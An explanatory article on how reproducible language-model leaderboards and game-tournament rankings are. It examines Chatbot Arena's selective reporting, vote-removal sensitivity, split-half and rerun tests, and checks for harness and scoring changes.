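Even a well-planned tournament produces only one set of results, so researchers can test whether its ranking holds up by recomputing it from the same results, leaving some of them out, or playing the games again. Researchers have examined Chatbot Arena, where visitors submit prompts and vote on pairs of anonymous answers, unusually closely in this way. A Bradley–Terry fit treats each vote like a two-player game, so the problems found there can also occur in game tournaments.

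### The best of several equal variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about two million of these contests. They found that developers could test several unreleased variants of a model under code names and publish only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 such variants on the main site, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

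Choosing the highest score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose ten variants have a true rating of 1,200:

1. After 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 347 / √1,000, or 11 points.
2. The ten measured ratings therefore scatter around 1,200 with a standard deviation of 11, purely by chance.
3. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre.
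4. The published rating will be about 1.54 × 11 = 17 points too high on average.

| Equal variants tested | Highest score, in standard errors above the truth | Average boost after 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference is 17 ± 30 points, well within the range of chance.

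LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also correctly notes that the two scores are statistically compatible, but a developer who publishes only the higher one still benefits from the noise. LMArena estimates this boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

The two sides disagree more about a simulation. Singh and colleagues describe a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text, and about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary. The 50-point gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than the noise after 1,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the site, objects that the simulation mixes chance with real differences between variants, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's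 job.

Both effects can occur together. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 11, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23. The highest-rated of ten variants then scores about 35 points above the average variant, of which about 27 points are real improvement and 8 are luck. The real improvement is legitimate if the developer releases that variant, although this still favours developers who can afford to test many.

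New votes can remove the part of a model's rating that came from luck. If luck in the first 3,000 votes raised the rating by 14 points, adding 2,000 new votes to the same average would reduce that boost to about 8.5. A rating calculated only from votes cast after the developer chose which variant to release would have no selection bias. As of April 2026, the site, now called Arena, still let developers test multiple private variants, but it marked a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived.

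These votes must also be for the same model. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard operators' statement that the Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The operators then added the public version as a separate entry. More votes for the customised version would have measured its performance more precisely, but would not have measured the public version's.

### Unequal sampling and retired models

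Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared in far more contests than others. On their busiest days, individual Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Ten times as many votes make a confidence interval about a third as wide. The extra votes don't bias the rating by themselves, and Arena reweights its votes to correct for unequal sampling.

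The extra contests give developers more data to train on. Singh and colleagues trained one model without Arena data and another with 70% Arena data. On a test made from Arena prompts, the first won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B and the second won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were almost the same. LMArena replied that the test uses only 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

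Another problem is that a retired model keeps a rating based on an older mix of prompts, while newer models are rated on the current mix. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing on the site, although its code listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts also changed over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

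To show the effect, the researchers simulated four models with different strengths at two tasks. Most of the first 1,000 contests used one task and most of the next 1,000 used the other. Retiring one model halfway changed the final order of the other three. A game league could have the same problem if it changed its rules or harness and kept the old ratings.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. Trying every combination is impossible, so they used a shortcut:

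1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models.
3. Remove the few votes that do most to keep the leading model ahead.
4. Fit the model again and check whether the order has changed.

The last step confirms every reversal that the method reports, although the shortcut may miss others. The table shows how many results were enough to swap first and second place:

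| Data | Results removed | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes decided the order of two versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of those versions lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets affect Bradley–Terry ratings more than ordinary losses do.

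Losing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The result shows that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, which a confidence interval for their difference would also show. The percentages are hard to compare between datasets of different sizes. Suppose two models each have 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, and one leads by just enough to be statistically significant. Reversing their order takes about 150 carefully chosen removals, or 2.5% of their combined votes. With 300,000 votes each, a lead that was just significant would reverse after removing 0.25%.

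The check is easy to apply to small tournaments. In the benchmark where every model played France, o3 led Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points after 20 games each. If one of o3's games was a solo win in 1913, worth 55 points, removing it would lower o3's average by 0.73 points and put Kimi-K2 first.

### Ten Eurogames, 480 matches

Zhang and colleagues ran several repeatability checks on their arena of ten Eurogames, modern board games in which players build resources and score in several ways. They entered 12 configurations, each a model with a particular harness, and had them play 48 three-player matches of each game. A configuration's score in a match is the share of opponents it finishes above, so without ties the three players get 100%, 50% and 0%. Its overall score is its average over the ten games.

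Each configuration played each game 12 times, four times in each seat, which cancels the seat effects in comparisons. Opponents could not be balanced as evenly. Each game's 48 matches contain 144 pairings, spread over 66 pairs of configurations. The average is about 2.2 meetings per pair, so some pairs must meet more often than others.

Resampling whole matches 5,000 times within each game gave 95% intervals of about 6 points either side of the overall scores. Only three of the 11 gaps between neighbouring ranks are clearly larger than their margins of error: third to fourth, ninth to tenth, and eleventh to twelfth. The intervals show how much the scores might change if the same configurations played the same ten games again, but don't account for a different choice of games.

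To test repeatability within each game, Zhang and colleagues split its 48 matches at random into two halves, ranked the configurations in each half and compared the rankings. They did this 2,000 times per game. Their measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which without ties is

**tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs**

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Its mean over all ten games was 0.47, so about 73% of pairs were ranked in the same order in both halves.

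The researchers also tested whether a ranking carries over to a new game. They averaged each configuration's scores over nine games and compared the resulting order with the order in the tenth. The mean tau was 0.66, and the nine-game order predicted 83.9% of the pairs correctly.

| Game | Agreement between two halves | Agreement with the other nine games |
|---|---|---|
| Splendor | 0.18 | 0.49 |
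| Azul | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 7 Wonders | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Carcassonne | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| The Castles of Burgundy | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Brass: Birmingham | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Wingspan | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Century: Spice Road | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Harmonies | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Ark Nova | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The columns are not directly comparable because half of one game gives each configuration only about six results, while nine full games give it 108. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if two halves of a tournament have a Pearson correlation of *r*, two full tournaments should have a correlation of 2*r* / (1 + *r*). Converting tau to a Pearson correlation and back, which assumes normally distributed scores, gives an estimated tau between two full tournaments of about 0.28 for Splendor and 0.77 for Ark Nova.

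The other nine games therefore predict the Splendor ranking better (0.49) than a second Splendor tournament of the same size probably would. Ark Nova's ranking, by contrast, seems repeatable but agrees less well with the other games, which suggests that Ark Nova rewards different abilities. For example, Qwen3.8-Max with the Qwen Code harness averaged 70.2% overall but only 37.5% in Ark Nova.

Shadarevian and colleagues used a milder test on their 50 betting games. They removed one game at a time and compared the new ranking with the full one, getting an average tau of 0.96. The two rankings share 49 games, so high agreement is almost guaranteed. Rankings from only five randomly chosen games still had a median correlation of 0.89 with the full ranking, but 5% of the correlations were below 0.68.

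### The same tournament played twice

Splitting a tournament in half estimates what a rerun would show. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) ran whole tournaments twice. Their game resembles Risk, in which players try to conquer a world map. The 50 players had different personas, such as a retired intelligence officer or a young child. A language model turned each persona into priorities, such as attacking the player with the most regions. Software then chose moves at random, weighted by those priorities.

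In one version, the model chose the priorities directly. In the other, it answered a personality questionnaire in character, and a formula converted the answers into priorities. Each tournament had 49 rounds of 25 two-player games, 1,225 games in all, and the players received TrueSkill ratings.

The final rankings of the two questionnaire tournaments had a correlation of only 0.278. For the directly chosen priorities, the correlation was 0.524. Licato and colleagues called the low figure counter-intuitive and could not explain it. They noted that the order of games affects TrueSkill ratings, but a simple calculation suggests that ordinary noise could be enough:

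1. Each player had 49 games. A win rate near 50% then has a standard error of √(0.25 / 49), or 7.1 percentage points, which is a variance of 51.
2. The correlation between two equally noisy runs is roughly the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences in strength. Here that is 28%, which leaves 72% for noise.
3. If the noise has a variance of 51, the differences in strength have a variance of 51 × 0.278 / 0.722, or about 20. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points.

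The low correlation is therefore to be expected if personas typically change a player's win rate by four or five points. Raising it to 0.9 would take about 23 times as many games, or roughly 29,000 per tournament. The apparent advantage of the direct method is uncertain. With 50 players, the two correlations have 95% intervals of about 0.00 to 0.52 and 0.29 to 0.70, and the difference between the correlations is not significant (p ≈ 0.15).

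By the same reasoning, a second full Eurogame tournament should have a correlation of about 0.97 with the first, even though it has fewer matches, because each configuration has 120 results instead of 49 and the overall scores range from 16% to 76%. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), 18 models set programming puzzles for each other. Every pairing was repeated three times, and the rankings from the three repeats had a correlation of about 0.95. The models' ratings run from 135 to 1,746, so most pairs are easy to order.

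Closely ranked models can change places even when the correlation for the whole table is high. The top two Eurogame configurations could easily do so. In Henniger and Poesia's bootstrap, the same two models led in the same order in 97% of resamples, but the same three filled the top three places in only 61%.

### Four reasons a ranking can change

A ranking may fail to repeat because of too few games, selective reporting, a changed harness or model version, or a different field. Each needs its own check:

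| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Too few games | Bootstrap whole games, compare random halves, or repeat the tournament |
| Selective reporting | List every variant tested, and rate the chosen one on new games |
| Changed harness or model version | Play the old and new versions from the same seeds, seats and opponents |
| Different field | Rate the models again without some opponents, and test them against a new group |

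Having too few games is the easiest problem to detect, provided the check counts results that depend on each other as one unit. A single run can be badly misleading. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), MiniMax-M2 earned ratings of 1,832, 1,503 and 1,483 in three runs on the same programming-contest problems. Kimi K2's three ratings were all between 1,919 and 1,948, so some models can need many more runs than others.

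The bootstrap and split halves can't detect selective reporting. If a developer publishes a variant because it had a lucky run, both halves of its results will usually look good. Only results collected after the choice are free of that luck. The same applies to a researcher who tries ten prompts over complete games and reports the best one.

A change of harness can also go unnoticed, because the table lists the model under the same name even if new prompts transform its results, as they did in Diplomacy. Zhang and colleagues ran two models in each of two harnesses, keeping the seeds, seats and opponents the same. With OpenCode, DeepSeek's V4-Flash scored 58.3% and Qwen3.8-Flash scored 33.3%. With Qwen Code, Qwen3.8-Flash led by 63.9% to 58.3%. Each score comes from only 18 matches. Qwen3.8-Flash gained 30.6 points more than V4-Flash from the switch, but the interval runs from −5.6 to 69.4,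 so this reversal also needs confirming with more games.

Changes in scoring can change a ranking without any new games. When Shadarevian and colleagues counted wins and losses instead of chips, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the old one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that many models changed position in autumn 2026 after the operators redefined a measure of how reliably models use the command line. Changing the judge can also reorder models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested 15 expected orderings with several language-model judges, and only eight held with every judge. Publishing the raw results and the scoring code lets others distinguish these effects from changes in the models.

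To check for field effects, organisers can refit the ratings without some entrants. When Shadarevian and colleagues used only the games between their nine original models, those models kept the same order as in the full field of twelve. This is reassuring, but unfamiliar opponents would be a harder test. SearchBot and BRBot changed places when researchers replaced their opponents.

### Reruns by other researchers

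Repeats by the original team share its software, prompts and choices, so they don't test whether the ranking depends on those. The research literature seems to contain no reruns of language-model game rankings by outside teams. Such reruns are expensive, and older models may no longer be available. Exact repeats are often impossible. Anyone can view all 54 completed matches of *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for two models, but running a match again from its seed won't reproduce it, because the seed doesn't control the models' replies. The game's engine is private, although researchers can ask for access.

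An outside team would need to decide in advance what counts as agreement. Requiring a model's new average to fall within its old 95% interval would be too strict, because the new average is noisy too. If nothing has changed and both tournaments are the same size, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √2 times that of either average, so the new average will fall inside the old interval only about 83% of the time. With 12 models, about two would miss their old intervals by chance.
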